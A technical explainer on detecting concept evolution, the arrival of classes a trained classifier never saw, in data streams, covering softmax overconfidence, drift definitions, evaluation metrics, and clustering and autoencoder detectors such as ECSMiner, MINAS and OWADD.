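# Detecting concept evolution in deep neural networks from a stream of data

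## Background: a trained classifier and a stream of new data

Concept evolution occurs when a class that was absent from a model's training data appears in a stream of data. A deep neural network that sorts images or records into a fixed set of classes has no output for the new class, so it assigns the new items to the classes it does have, and nothing in its output marks the mistake. Detecting concept evolution means noticing that a new class has appeared while its items are still arriving, usually before anyone has checked what they are. Detection methods come from research on data streams and on deep networks that can reject unfamiliar inputs.

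### From image to label

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. For example, *DeepStreamCE* (Chambers, Gaber and Abdallah, 2020) trains a network on only two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs. It trains the network on airplanes and automobiles, then gives it photographs of frogs.

Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. It processes them in layers. Every unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often one that replaces negative values with zero (the "ReLU"). Following the equations that Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, set out, with h₀ as the input,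 layer k computes

hₖ = max(0, Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

where training has fixed the weights Wₖ and the constants bₖ. The convolutional layers common in image networks are a special case of the same formula.

A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The vector of all activations at one layer is an embedding, a compact description of the input. Many methods use the embedding from the layer just before the output because the network has by then turned pixels into features that help separate the training classes. But features that separate airplanes from automobiles may not distinguish a new class, such as frogs, from either.

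The last layer turns this embedding into one number per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, …, zₙ of the n classes into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The results are all positive and sum to one. The network's label is the class with the largest probability, and people usually call that probability the network's confidence.

### Why a frog comes out as an automobile

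The softmax can give a frog the same probability of being an automobile as it gives a car. Suppose a photograph of a car produces made-up logits of 3 for airplane and 6 for automobile. Since exp(3) is about 20 and exp(6) is about 403, the softmax gives automobile 403/423, or 95%. Now suppose a photograph of a frog produces −4 for airplane and −1 for automobile, because it mostly lacks the features of either vehicle. The exponentials are 0.018 and 0.368, so automobile again gets 95%.

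The two answers agree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the difference is 3 in both cases. Softmax discards any information about the frog that the overall level of the logits carried. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) gives a four-class example in which the logits [0, 5, 0, 0] and [−5, 0, −5, −5] yield the same confidence in the second class, although the evidence behind the second set is far weaker. (The paper prints that confidence as roughly 0.88, but the formula gives 0.98.) The two-class network also can't assign a low probability to both classes, because the probabilities must sum to one and the larger is therefore at least 50%.

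*Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) makes the hidden assumption explicit by defining the softmax output as the probability of a class given that the input belongs to one of the known classes. Under this definition, the 95% is a sensible answer to the question "if this is an airplane or an automobile, which is it?", but a frog is neither. When a classifier assumes that every input belongs to a known class, researchers say it has a closed set of classes. Adding an "other" class to the training data helps with the examples the designers include, but as *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) points out, nobody can train on all possible unknown objects.

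The network must choose a class, but its probabilities could still be close to 50–50. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute lopsided probabilities to the exponential, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. They gave pure random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

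Hein and colleagues proved a stronger result for ReLU networks, that scaling up almost any input eventually drives the confidence toward 100%. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function inside each. As an input is scaled up, it moves outward along a ray that eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there, every logit changes at a constant rate, so unless two rates tie, the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly cover photographs, but Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on them. A network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes had an average confidence of 0.95 on test images of those classes, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, and 0.76 on images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 different classes. When they retrained the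 network to give low confidence on noise, its average confidence fell to 0.26 on house numbers but stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like the training data.

Still, 0.76 is lower than 0.95, and a detector can use that gap. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed flagging any input on which the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, and this remains the standard baseline. In their tests, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was more confident on a CIFAR-10 image than on a photograph of a scene in about 95% of random pairs. The figure was 75% for newsgroup posts (chance is 50%), where the unfamiliar posts came from topics held out of the same collection. The held-out topics better represent a new class, because a new class will often resemble the old ones.

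Better networks still have this problem. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) used DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, to classify plankton. In three collections, 28.0%, 50.4% and 38.5% of the images from unknown classes received a confidence above 0.90. Each unknown class was mostly mistaken for one or a few particular known classes, so to someone reading only the labels, it would look as if a familiar species was becoming more common. With birds, *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) found that a classifier built on the same pretrained network wrongly accepted 16% of unknown-species images overall, but 44% of those it scored at 0.9 or more. Low confidence is therefore some evidence of a new class, but it is least reliable when the new class looks like a known one.

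### What a stream changes

A data stream is a sequence of inputs that arrive in order, with no fixed end. A program that monitors a stream can usually read each input only once or a few times, and it cannot store them all.

A program usually processes a stream in windows, which are blocks of consecutive items examined together. A sliding window holds the most recent W items and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) compares it with exponential fading, which stores no past items. At each step, the program multiplies its running counts by a factor and then adds the new item. A factor of 0.9, for example, gives an effective memory of roughly ten items. Fading uses little memory, and its statistics change smoothly. A sliding window needs more memory, and its statistics can jump when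 a burst of old items drops out, but items that have left the window no longer affect the statistics.

A short window may contain no examples of a new class. If one item in a hundred is a frog, for example, a window of 50 items contains no frog about 60% of the time. A longer window is more likely to contain one but takes longer to fill.

In a realistic stream, labels may arrive late or never, so an operator can't rely on watching the error rate. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) describes such a stream as a mix of unlabelled inputs and labels for earlier inputs. The label delay is the time between an input and its label, and it is infinite for an item that nobody ever labels. Prati and de Faria give the example of card fraud, which takes weeks to confirm. They also describe a harder case, in which a lender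 learns whether a loan goes bad only for the applicants it accepted, so the model's own decisions determine which of its mistakes can be discovered. With concept evolution, as Gomes and colleagues note, some unlabelled items belong to a class that no one has yet identified, so there may be no correct label to give them.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, judge error monitoring impractical for streams with long label delays. The alternative is to monitor quantities that need no labels, such as the distribution of the inputs or of the network's predictions. However, no label-free method can detect a change in the correct labels if the distribution of the inputs stays the same. New classes are more likely to be detectable, because their inputs look different from those of known classes, as frogs do from cars,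 and this difference should leave some trace in the embeddings.

### Reference data and the two phases

To notice such a trace, a detector needs reference data, which are data from before deployment that show what normal looks like. These are often the training set itself. Most detectors use them in two phases. In the offline phase, the detector passes the reference data through the network and stores a summary of the resulting embeddings or errors. In the online phase, it computes the same summary for each new item or window and measures how far it lies from the stored one. For instance, Chambers and colleagues compare each new image with stored activations from training images of its predicted class.

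The reference can come from the stream instead of the training set. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition in Tabular Non-stationary Data Streams* (2026) uses the first batch of the stream, without labels, as its offline phase and keeps a buffer of 1,000 reference errors. This is useful when the training data are unavailable, but it assumes that the first batch was normal.

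The reference can also change over time. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, distinguish reference windows that keep the same items until a reset, windows that grow as items arrive, and windows that slide behind the current one. A fixed reference becomes outdated as harmless changes accumulate. A sliding reference adapts to these changes, but a new class that arrives slowly may become part of it before the class looks unusual.

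### Counting hits and misses

In each test run, Chambers and colleagues showed their detector 250 images of the known classes and 250 of the new one. Suppose that a detector in such a test produced these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged as new | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs (new class) | 150 true positives | 100 false negatives | 250 |
| Airplanes and automobiles (known classes) | 50 false positives | 200 true negatives | 250 |

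Precision is the share of flagged items that are new, here 150/200 = 0.75. Recall is the share of new items that the detector flags, here 150/250 = 0.60. The F-measure (or F1) combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67, and is low if either one is low. The 50 false positives are false alarms, where the detector signals a change but nothing relevant has changed.

Testing on an even split of old and new classes makes precision look much better than it would be in use. On a stream of 10,000 items that includes 100 frogs, the same detector would still flag 60 of the frogs and 20% of everything else, which is now 1,980 items. Its precision would drop from 0.75 to about 0.03, and its operator would probably switch it off.

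Many detectors raise alarms about the stream as a whole rather than classifying each item, so the table no longer quite fits. Cerqueira and colleagues point out that true negatives stop being meaningful, because there are endlessly many moments when nothing changes and no alarm sounds. Evaluators instead set a maximum acceptable delay after each known change and check which alarms fall within that period. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, count the first alarm in the period as a true detection, any further ones in it as repeated alarms, and all alarms outside it as false alarms.

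Suppose frogs start to appear at item 10,000 of a 12,000-item stream, the maximum delay is 500 items, and alarms sound at items 7,200, 10,180 and 10,300. The first alarm is false, the second is a true detection, and the third is a repeat. The detection delay is the number of items (or the time) between the change and the true detection, which here is 180 items, or 0.36 of the maximum.

Comparing false alarm rates between papers takes some care because they define the term differently. Iovine and colleagues divide false alarms by all alarms except repeats, which gives one in two here. Cerqueira and colleagues divide false alarms by the length of the stream, which gives one per 12,000 items for the same detector.

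Average delay can also mislead, because it covers only the changes that a detector caught. A detector that misses nine out of ten new classes but reports the tenth immediately has an excellent average delay, so Cerqueira and colleagues advise reading delay together with recall. They also note that a detector generally becomes more accurate with more data, but that waiting for more data lengthens the delay. The acceptable delay depends on the application.

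## What counts as concept evolution

A class can be new to a model or new to a stream, and formal definitions of concept evolution differ on which they mean. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, define it relative to the model. They write L_off for the set of labels that the model learned in training. Concept evolution expands this set to

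L_on = L_off ∪ {ℓ₁, …, ℓₖ}

where the k added labels belong to classes that the model never trained on. For a network that knows airplanes and automobiles, L_on might add frogs. Sun, Tang and colleagues, in *Online Ensemble Learning of Data Streams with Gradually Evolved Classes*, define it relative to the stream. They write Cₜ for the set of classes that have a positive probability at time t, and a class emerges at t if it belongs to Cₜ but to none of the earlier sets. The two definitions agree on frogs that have never appeared before, but they can disagree about a class that leaves and comes back.

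Oliveira and colleagues add a class to L_on when a method detects it. Read literally, this would mean that an undetected class isn't concept evolution, so no detector could miss one. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, avoid this problem by defining a class y as new if its probability Pₜ(y) is 0 at time t and Pᵤ(y) is greater than 0 at a later time u. Frogs then count as soon as they have any chance of appearing, whether or not a method detects them.

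### Where a new class fits in the joint distribution

Let X be an input and y its correct label. The joint distribution P(X, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two, and stream researchers often call this distribution the "concept". Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, factor it in two ways:

P(X, y) = P(X) P(y|X) = P(y) P(X|y)

Here P(X) is the distribution of inputs regardless of label, and P(y|X) is the probability of each label for a given input. P(y) is each class's share of the stream, and P(X|y) is the distribution of inputs within a class.

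Bayram and colleagues point out that a change in one factor forces a change in at least one other. Suppose airplanes rise from 50% to 80% of a stream of airplane and automobile photographs, while each class looks the same as before. In the second factorization, only P(y) has changed. But P(y|X) has changed too, because a blurred photograph of a kind equally common in both classes used to have a 50% chance of being an airplane and now has an 80% chance. P(X) has also changed, since more of the photographs now show airplanes.

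The table gives four kinds of change in their simplest forms. Real streams often mix them.

| Change | Example | Class shares | Appearance of known classes | Distribution of inputs | Label given the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | More photographs come from night-time | May change | Usually changes | Changes | Same |
| Label drift | Airplanes rise from 50% to 80% | Change | Same | Changes | Changes for ambiguous inputs |
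| Changed labelling rule | A new tax law redefines "compliant" | Usually change | Usually changes | Same | Changes |
| New class | Frogs become 10% of the stream | Frogs rise from 0 to 10% | Same | Changes | Changes only for inputs that could be frogs |

The last row assumes that the known classes keep their appearance. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, study this case and motivate it with medical diagnosis. The prevalence of known diseases rises and falls while their symptoms stay the same, and then a new disease such as COVID-19 arrives. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption. They write the later stream as a mixture, whose inputs have the distribution

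P_later(X) = (1 − α) P_known(X) + α P_new(X)

where α is the new class's share. P_known describes the known classes as they look later, which may differ from how they looked in training. Chaudhari and colleagues call that difference background shift.

### Is a new class a kind of drift?

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define concept drift as any change in P(X, y), and *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) still uses this definition. By this definition, the appearance of a new class is drift. Webb and colleagues call it a special case of drift, and Bayram and colleagues classify it as a change in P(y). *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) also lists it as a type of drift that can occur only in classification, because a model that predicts a number has no classes.

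Other researchers treat concept drift and concept evolution as separate problems. Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009) complained in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints* that most stream classifiers handled drift but assumed a fixed number of classes. Oliveira and colleagues also describe drift and evolution as two phenomena, but they formally define drift as a change in the stream's underlying distribution, which also covers the appearance of a new class.

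The broad definition of drift is mathematically consistent and includes new classes. In practice, though, it is useful to reserve "drift" for changes within the known classes, because new classes call for a different repair. After a change within the known classes, an operator can retrain the network with the same outputs. A new class, such as frogs, needs an output that the network doesn't have, and someone has to identify the class before adding the output. If a detector reports both as "drift", the operator can't tell which repair to make.

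The names for the narrower kinds of drift are even less settled. Bayram and colleagues use "prior probability shift" for a change in P(y), but Webb and colleagues give it as another name for a change in P(y|X). Hinder and colleagues use "virtual drift" for a change in P(X), while Oliveira and colleagues use it for a change in P(X|y). Comparing papers by their formulas is therefore safer than comparing them by these names.

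### Outliers, unfamiliar inputs and open-set recognition

A single anomalous example is weak evidence of a new class. Webb and colleagues define an outlier as one example that is anomalous at the time it occurs. They distinguish it from a blip, which is a short run of examples that belong together, such as an online shop's sales on Cyber Monday. Bayram and colleagues describe a proposal to count a change as drift only if it lasts for at least two points in time, which would exclude momentary noise. To identify a new class, Masud and colleagues require a group of outliers that are close to one another and far from the known classes.

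An out-of-distribution input is any input that differs from the training data, whatever the reason. A frog may qualify, but so may an automobile photographed through a cracked lens. A detector that counts out-of-distribution inputs would raise an alarm when the lens cracks, even though every object photographed belongs to a known class. It would also miss a new class whose members look like ordinary automobiles.

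In open-set recognition, a system must classify items from known classes and reject the rest. If frogs are an unknown class, a system that rejects every frog image has handled the frogs correctly, but it hasn't established that those images belong together or when they began to arrive.

Methods also differ in the data they can use. Garg and colleagues explain that open-set adaptation methods have unlabelled data containing the new class, whereas out-of-distribution detectors do not. A stream detector starts without such data and collects it over time. If frogs are the new class, the detector has only its reference data when the first frog arrives, but after a few hundred frogs it can compare them with one another.

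### How a new class arrives

Researchers usually distinguish four patterns of drift over time, and all four can apply to a new class. *CaDrift* (2026) defines a change as abrupt if it happens in a single time step. In a gradual change, the old and new distributions coexist for a while before the new one takes over. Webb and colleagues call this mixing "probabilistic" and use "gradual" for any change made up of small steps. An incremental change alters the distribution slightly at every step, and a recurrent change brings back an old concept.

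A new class can arrive abruptly or gradually. Suppose frogs will eventually make up 10% of a stream. If they arrive abruptly, the first 1,000 items after the change contain about 100 frogs. If their share instead rises evenly from zero to 10% over 10,000 items, the first 1,000 items contain about five. Sun and colleagues argue that gradual arrival is more realistic, since a topic on Twitter, for example, may start with a few participants and take time to spread. They found that earlier methods for handling new classes implicitly assumed abrupt arrival, and they warn that the first examples of a gradual class may be too few to form clusters.

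When a new class arrives incrementally, it is harder to say when it began. *Data Stream Clustering* (2020) describes items of an old class that turn step by step into a new one, passing through transitional forms that need not belong to either. For example, a camera over a pond would record tadpoles growing into frogs. Detection delay then depends on which half-grown animal the evaluator counts as the first frog.

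### Hard cases

Suppose a classifier has the label "dog", and a breed that was absent from its training data becomes popular. The set of labels hasn't changed, so this is drift within a known class. Webb and colleagues give a similar example, a new form of fraud in a stream that already has the label "fraud", and call it subconcept drift. If the classifier sorted dogs by breed, the same change would be concept evolution. A detector given only unlabelled images has no information about which labels people intend to use, so it may report a new class in both cases. Even when the new breed belongs to a known class, the operator might want the alarm if the network misclassifies the breed as a wolf.

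A class that returns after a year can count as new or old, depending on what it is compared with. If the network trained on frogs and still recognizes them, their return isn't concept evolution. Masud and colleagues use a group of models that vote, and they replace old models as the stream continues. They call a class "existing" only if at least one current model has trained on it, so a class becomes new again once every model trained on it has been replaced. Suppose instead that frogs first appeared after training, disappeared, and returned before anyone retrained the network. Sun and colleagues would call them a recurring class. Oliveira and colleagues would still call them new, because they consider a class novel until the model trains on it. This last definition is more useful for a fixed network, which has no output for frogs either time.

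The return may also be predictable. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves "concept drift" for unforeseeable changes, so it excludes the yearly cycle of hot summers and cold winters, while Webb and colleagues count the seasons as cyclical drift. Predictability doesn't affect whether a class is new to the model. For example, a network that has never trained on a migratory bird species will mislabel it even if the species arrives every April.

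A new class that looks like an old one still counts as concept evolution, but the inputs may not reveal it. Suppose a stream is half airplanes and half automobiles, and then realistic model cars, which deserve their own label, come to make up 10% of it. If nobody can tell the model cars from real ones in a photograph, 45% of the images now seem to show airplanes and 55% automobiles. The same images would result if real automobiles had become more common, so the change in the input distribution doesn't distinguish a new class from label drift.

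A deliberately altered image may seem to belong to a new class when it doesn't. Someone might change a photograph of an automobile slightly so that the network classifies it as an airplane. The correct label is still "automobile", so this isn't concept evolution, however unusual the network's activations are. If an attacker sends many such images, the distribution of inputs changes, and Bayram and colleagues list adversarial activity among the causes of drift. An alarm would then be useful to a security team, but someone evaluating the detection of new classes would count it as a false alarm.

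Finally, a label can change its meaning while the inputs stay the same. In an example from Webb and colleagues, a change in tax law alters which taxpayers belong to the class "compliant". This is drift in P(y|X), because no new class has appeared. Sometimes such a change is deliberate and documented, so nobody needs to detect it. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) assumes that the revised rule is available and works out directly how it changes the labels of past data.

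### What unlabelled data can reveal

Suppose the detector has no information about the new tax law, and taxpayers file the same kinds of returns as before. Without labels, the detector has only the returns and what the network computes from them, including its activations and confidence. If the network stays fixed, all of these are functions of X.

Since P(X) is the same before and after the law changes, a window of 500 returns has the same distribution in both periods (treating the returns as independent draws). Any statistic the detector computes from the window therefore has the same distribution too. A detector that raised false alarms on 5% of windows before the change will raise alarms on 5% of windows after it, which is no better than raising them at random at the same rate.

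The experiments in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) are consistent with this argument. On data in which only P(y|X) changed, every label-free measure tested showed a change of exactly zero in every window and in both domains.

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) seems to contradict this by proposing a method that can "vicariously track changes to P(Y|X)" without labels. The method uses the classifier in the detector to separate changes that affect classification from those that don't. This can reduce false alarms, but the classifier's output is still a function of X, so the method can follow a change in P(y|X) only when P(X) changes too. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states the limit more carefully: without labels, a detector can find changes in P(X) alone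 or in both P(X) and P(y|X).

A new class usually does change P(X). If the known classes keep both their appearance and their relative proportions, the mixture formula gives

P_later(X) − P_earlier(X) = α [P_new(X) − P_earlier(X)]

The difference is zero only if the new class's share, α, is zero or the new class looks exactly like the existing mixture of classes. It grows with α and with how distinct the new class looks. Even a very distinct class makes only a small difference while it is rare. If frogs make up 1% of the stream, the share of images with any given property can rise by at most one percentage point.

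Hinder and colleagues prove that, equivalently, a distribution drifts over time exactly when the data and their arrival times are statistically dependent. If frogs first appear at item 10,000, we can tell that any photograph of a frog arrived at that point or later. But if the new law doesn't affect the contents of a tax return, we can't tell from those contents whether the return arrived before or after the law changed.

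Some new classes don't change the inputs at all. Webb and colleagues give the example of a business that predicts which option a user will select on a web page, and then adds an option. The label set has grown, but the users may be the same people as before. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) distinguishes problems in which the class determines the features from problems in which the label follows from the behaviour of the instance. Being a frog makes an animal look like a frog, so a new frog class brings new inputs, whereas a new option on a web page changes what users choose without changing the users. Label-free detection is therefore much more likely to work on photographs than on customer choices.

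Going the other way, from a change in P(X) to a new class, takes further assumptions. Suppose a detector knows only one class, automobiles, and records only whether each photograph is bright or dark. In the reference data half of the photographs are bright. Later, 30% are bright and 70% are dark. At least three explanations fit:

- Automobiles are still half bright and half dark, and make up 60% of the stream. A new class makes up the other 40%, and all its photographs are dark.
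- Automobiles are still half bright and half dark but make up only 40% of the stream. The new class makes up 60%, and one in six of its photographs is bright.
- There is no new class, and people now photograph automobiles more often at night.

Garg and colleagues rule out the third explanation by assuming that known classes don't change in appearance. They also prove that the new class's share can be recovered only if some kind of input never occurs in the new class. If the new class contains no bright photographs, the second explanation is ruled out too, and the new class's share must be 40%.

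If the known classes can change in appearance, those conditions are no longer enough. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there are cases in which a perfect classifier exists but the algorithm's expected error is at least 50%. They replace the assumption of fixed appearance with two others. First, some classifier of the kind the algorithm can learn must separate the new class from the known ones without error. Second, the known classes must produce only inputs that the training distribution could also have produced. The proportions of day and night photographs can then change, as long as the training data included both. But if the training data contained no snow and the camera moves to a snowy road, the second assumption fails, and a detector that relies on it may report snow-covered automobiles as a new class.

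## Finding new classes by clustering and reconstruction error

Masud and colleagues define a new class by separation and cohesion, meaning that its items lie far from every known class and close to one another. For example, photographs of fifty frogs lie far from photographs of cars and near one another. A corrupted photograph of a car may also lie far from other cars, but it probably lies far from other corrupted photographs too.

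OLINDDA (Spinosa, de Carvalho and Gama, *Olindda*, 2007), ECSMiner (Masud and colleagues) and MINAS (de Faria, Carvalho and Gama, *MINAS*, 2015) implement this idea. All three draw a boundary around the known classes, put items outside it into a buffer, and search the buffer for a coherent group. Most of their original tests used tables with a few dozen numerical columns, such as records of network connections.

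### The boundary and the buffer

ECSMiner processes a stream in chunks of 2,000 items. Once the labels for a chunk have arrived, it groups the items into 50 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres so that items lie close to their nearest centre. For each cluster it stores the centre, the number of items, their mean distance from the centre, and a radius that reaches the farthest item, then discards the items. The 50 balls defined by these centres and radii together form the boundary.

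ECSMiner keeps six models, each with its own classifier and boundary. If a new item falls inside at least one boundary, the classifiers vote on its label. Otherwise, it goes into the buffer.

MINAS has a single model with about 100 small clusters per class and sets each cluster's radius from the standard deviation of the distances to its centre. An item within the radius of its nearest cluster gets that cluster's label, and any other item goes into the buffer as "unknown". MINAS needs labels only for its initial training, whereas ECSMiner assumes that every item's label eventually arrives, after a delay of 1,000 items in the main experiments.

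OLINDDA also builds clusters, but it treats all familiar data as one "normal" class. To use it with a network trained on several classes, an operator would have to merge the classes or run one copy of OLINDDA per class.

The buffer also needs a rule for removing items. ECSMiner removes an item when it is more than 2,000 items old, when an updated model covers it, or when its label shows that it belongs to a known class. MINAS removes old items because those that have not formed a group by then are probably noise.

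### Testing for a coherent group

To test for cohesion, ECSMiner compares two distances for each item x in the buffer. D_out is the mean distance from x to its q nearest neighbours in the buffer. D_min is the mean distance from x to its q nearest neighbours in the closest known class. The score, called the q-neighbourhood silhouette coefficient or q-NSC, is

q-NSC(x) = (D_min − D_out) / max(D_min, D_out)

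The score ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a photograph of a frog has a mean distance of 8 to the nearest known class and 2 to the other unknowns. Its score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. A corrupted photograph with a mean distance of 8 to the nearest known class and 10 to the other unknowns scores (8 − 10)/10 = −0.2.

ECSMiner declares a new class when more than q items (50 by default) have positive scores with respect to all six models. Computing the score for every item would be slow, so ECSMiner clusters the buffer and scores the clusters instead. Masud and colleagues calculate, under some simplifying assumptions, that this changes the score by at most 1/30 when the approximate score is at least 0.9. The approximate score was usually that high for real new classes in their data.

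MINAS also clusters its buffer, and keeps a cluster if it has enough items and its centre is farther from the nearest known centre than its items typically are from their own centre. OLINDDA likewise requires clusters to be cohesive and representative (Gama, de Carvalho and Spinosa, 2009, *Novelty detection with application to data streams*). Masud and colleagues object that OLINDDA would never detect a new class that is sparser than the normal class.

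In a test on Forest Cover, map data in which the class is the type of forest, 12,226 of the first 100,000 items came from new classes. ECSMiner missed 15 of these, while a version of OLINDDA with one model per class missed 1,937 and a version with a single model missed 7,053. But ECSMiner also raised more false alarms. Over the whole stream it wrongly flagged 3.0% of the items from known classes, compared with 1.1% for OLINDDA with one model per class and 0.2% with a single model. The comparison also favours ECSMiner because it was built for several known classes, whereas OLINDDA was designed for only one.

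A positive score doesn't show that a group is a class. Fifty photographs of cars taken through the same cracked lens might lie far from ordinary cars and close to one another, and ECSMiner would then label them a new class.

### When an old class moves

The general problem in the cracked lens example is that a known class can move outside its old boundary and stay coherent. Mendelson and Lerner, in *Online Cluster Drift Detection for Novelty Detection in Data Streams*, argue that drift and the appearance of new classes interfere with each other, so a method should handle them jointly.

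ECSMiner relies on labels to adapt to drift. After each labelled chunk, it trains a new model and discards whichever of the seven models makes the most errors on that chunk. Masud and colleagues tested it on a synthetic stream with drift but no new classes, and it raised no false alarms. However, only the labelling rule changed in that stream, not the positions of the inputs, which the detector uses to find new classes. Their other synthetic stream is a better test because the inputs drifted as well. ECSMiner wrongly flagged only 0.02% of items from known classes there, but labels arrived after 1,000 items, so it could update its boundaries as the inputs drifted.

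MINAS has no labels to use, so it measures the distance from a new cluster to the nearest known cluster. If this distance is below a threshold T, MINAS treats the new cluster as an extension of the known class; otherwise it marks the cluster as a "novelty pattern". By default, T is 1.1 times the standard deviation of the distances between the known cluster's items and its centre.

Suppose the new cluster is 8 units from the nearest known cluster. If the known cluster's standard deviation is 5, T is 5.5 and MINAS labels the new cluster a novelty. If the standard deviation is 10, T is 11 and MINAS adds the same cluster to the known class. The rule relies on old classes moving in short steps and new classes appearing farther away, and either assumption can fail.

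In some of de Faria and colleagues' experiments, MINAS mistook new classes for extensions of old ones. This happened after the first 100,000 items of a synthetic stream with 20 classes, some of them close together or overlapping, even though the number of unknown items rose whenever a new class arrived. MINAS made the same mistake on the network-connection data with two other rules for setting the threshold T. With a small T, it instead splits the stream into many supposed novelties.

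### What the buffer costs

Clustering methods detect a new class only after enough of its items have arrived. With ECSMiner's default settings, a class that makes up 1% of the stream contributes about 20 of the latest 2,000 items, fewer than the 51 ECSMiner needs, so it would usually miss the class until labels arrived. A lower q makes the method faster but less reliable. In tests on Forest Cover, raising q reduced false alarms up to a point, but too large a q made ECSMiner miss new classes. Masud and colleagues recommend a value between 20 and 100.

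de Faria and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their main setting waits for 2,000 unknown items before clustering them. Clustering after only 50 gave the best results on the 20-class stream, but it also produced more novelty patterns than the other settings.

The buffer also takes up memory because it stores complete inputs. 2,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels contain about 6.1 million numbers. Larger photographs would need far more, and keeping them might raise privacy problems that a summary would avoid.

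Distances separate classes less well as the number of dimensions grows. As a simplified example, suppose that every coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that the new class differs from a known one by 5 in a single coordinate. Two items of the same class are typically √(2d) apart, where d is the number of coordinates, and two items of different classes are typically √(2d + 25) apart. With 10 coordinates, these distances are 4.5 and 6.7, and the q-NSC formula gives 0.33. With the 3,072 coordinates of a small photograph, the distances are 78.4 and 78.5, and the score drops to 0.002 because random variation in the other coordinates hides the same difference of 5.

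Masud and colleagues call ECSMiner scalable to high-dimensional data, but their scalability test measured running time, not accuracy, and went up to only 60 dimensions. A neural network can make high-dimensional data easier to handle by turning each input into a shorter, more informative list of numbers, so some detectors cluster activations instead of raw inputs. Others reduce each input to one number.

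### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input to its output, usually through a layer too narrow to hold all of it. It has to learn regularities in its training data, so it tends to copy familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The difference between input and output is the reconstruction error.

*Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (Li, Malialis and Polycarpou, 2026) combines an autoencoder with a classifier. The method stores recent items from each known class and sets the class's threshold to the largest reconstruction error among them. If an item's error exceeds the threshold for its predicted class, the item goes into a queue, and the method treats 30 such items as a new class.

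This needs far fewer items than ECSMiner, but the method declares a class without testing the queued items for cohesion. It discards items far from the centre of the queue only after declaring the class, before it trains on them. The queue also fills slowly even when nothing has changed. If old and new errors have the same distribution, about one new item in 1,001 will have an error above the maximum of 1,000 stored errors. After roughly 30,000 items of the main class, the queue would hold thirty such items, and the method would declare a class that doesn't exist. Most of the test streams had 15,000 items or fewer, too short to reveal this.

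### The Open World Autoencoding Drift Detector

*Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* presents Komorniczak's detector, OWADD, which uses reconstruction errors both to signal changes in the stream and to flag individual items that may belong to a new class. These tasks conflict because the change alarm should reset after each change, whereas a new class should remain "new" until someone has identified it. OWADD therefore has two autoencoders, which start as identical copies trained on the first batch of 200 items and then change independently.

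The drift autoencoder computes the error of each item as the sum of the absolute differences between its input and output values. OWADD puts the errors from the first batches into a reference buffer until it holds 1,000. From then on, it processes each batch as follows:

1. It draws 30 random errors from the buffer and 30 from the current batch.
2. It runs a one-sided t-test, which asks whether the mean error in the batch is higher than in the buffer by more than chance would explain. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a positive result.
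3. It repeats this 15 times with new random draws.
4. If more than 30% of the tests are positive, which means at least five, it raises an alarm, retrains the drift autoencoder on the current batch and empties the buffer.

All 15 tests draw from the same 200 errors, so an unusual batch can produce several false positives at once. Five or more false positives therefore occur in more than the roughly 0.06% of unchanged batches expected if the tests were independent. Because the test is one-sided, OWADD misses any change that makes items easier to reconstruct. After each alarm, it can't detect anything until five more batches have refilled the buffer.

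The other autoencoder identifies items of new classes. OWADD fits a kernel density estimate, which is a smoothed histogram, to the reconstruction errors from the first batch. It flags a later item as unknown if the estimated density at the item's error is below 0.02. Most flagged items have unusually large errors, although an item with an unusually small error could also be flagged. This autoencoder changes only when an operator confirms a new class and asks for an update.

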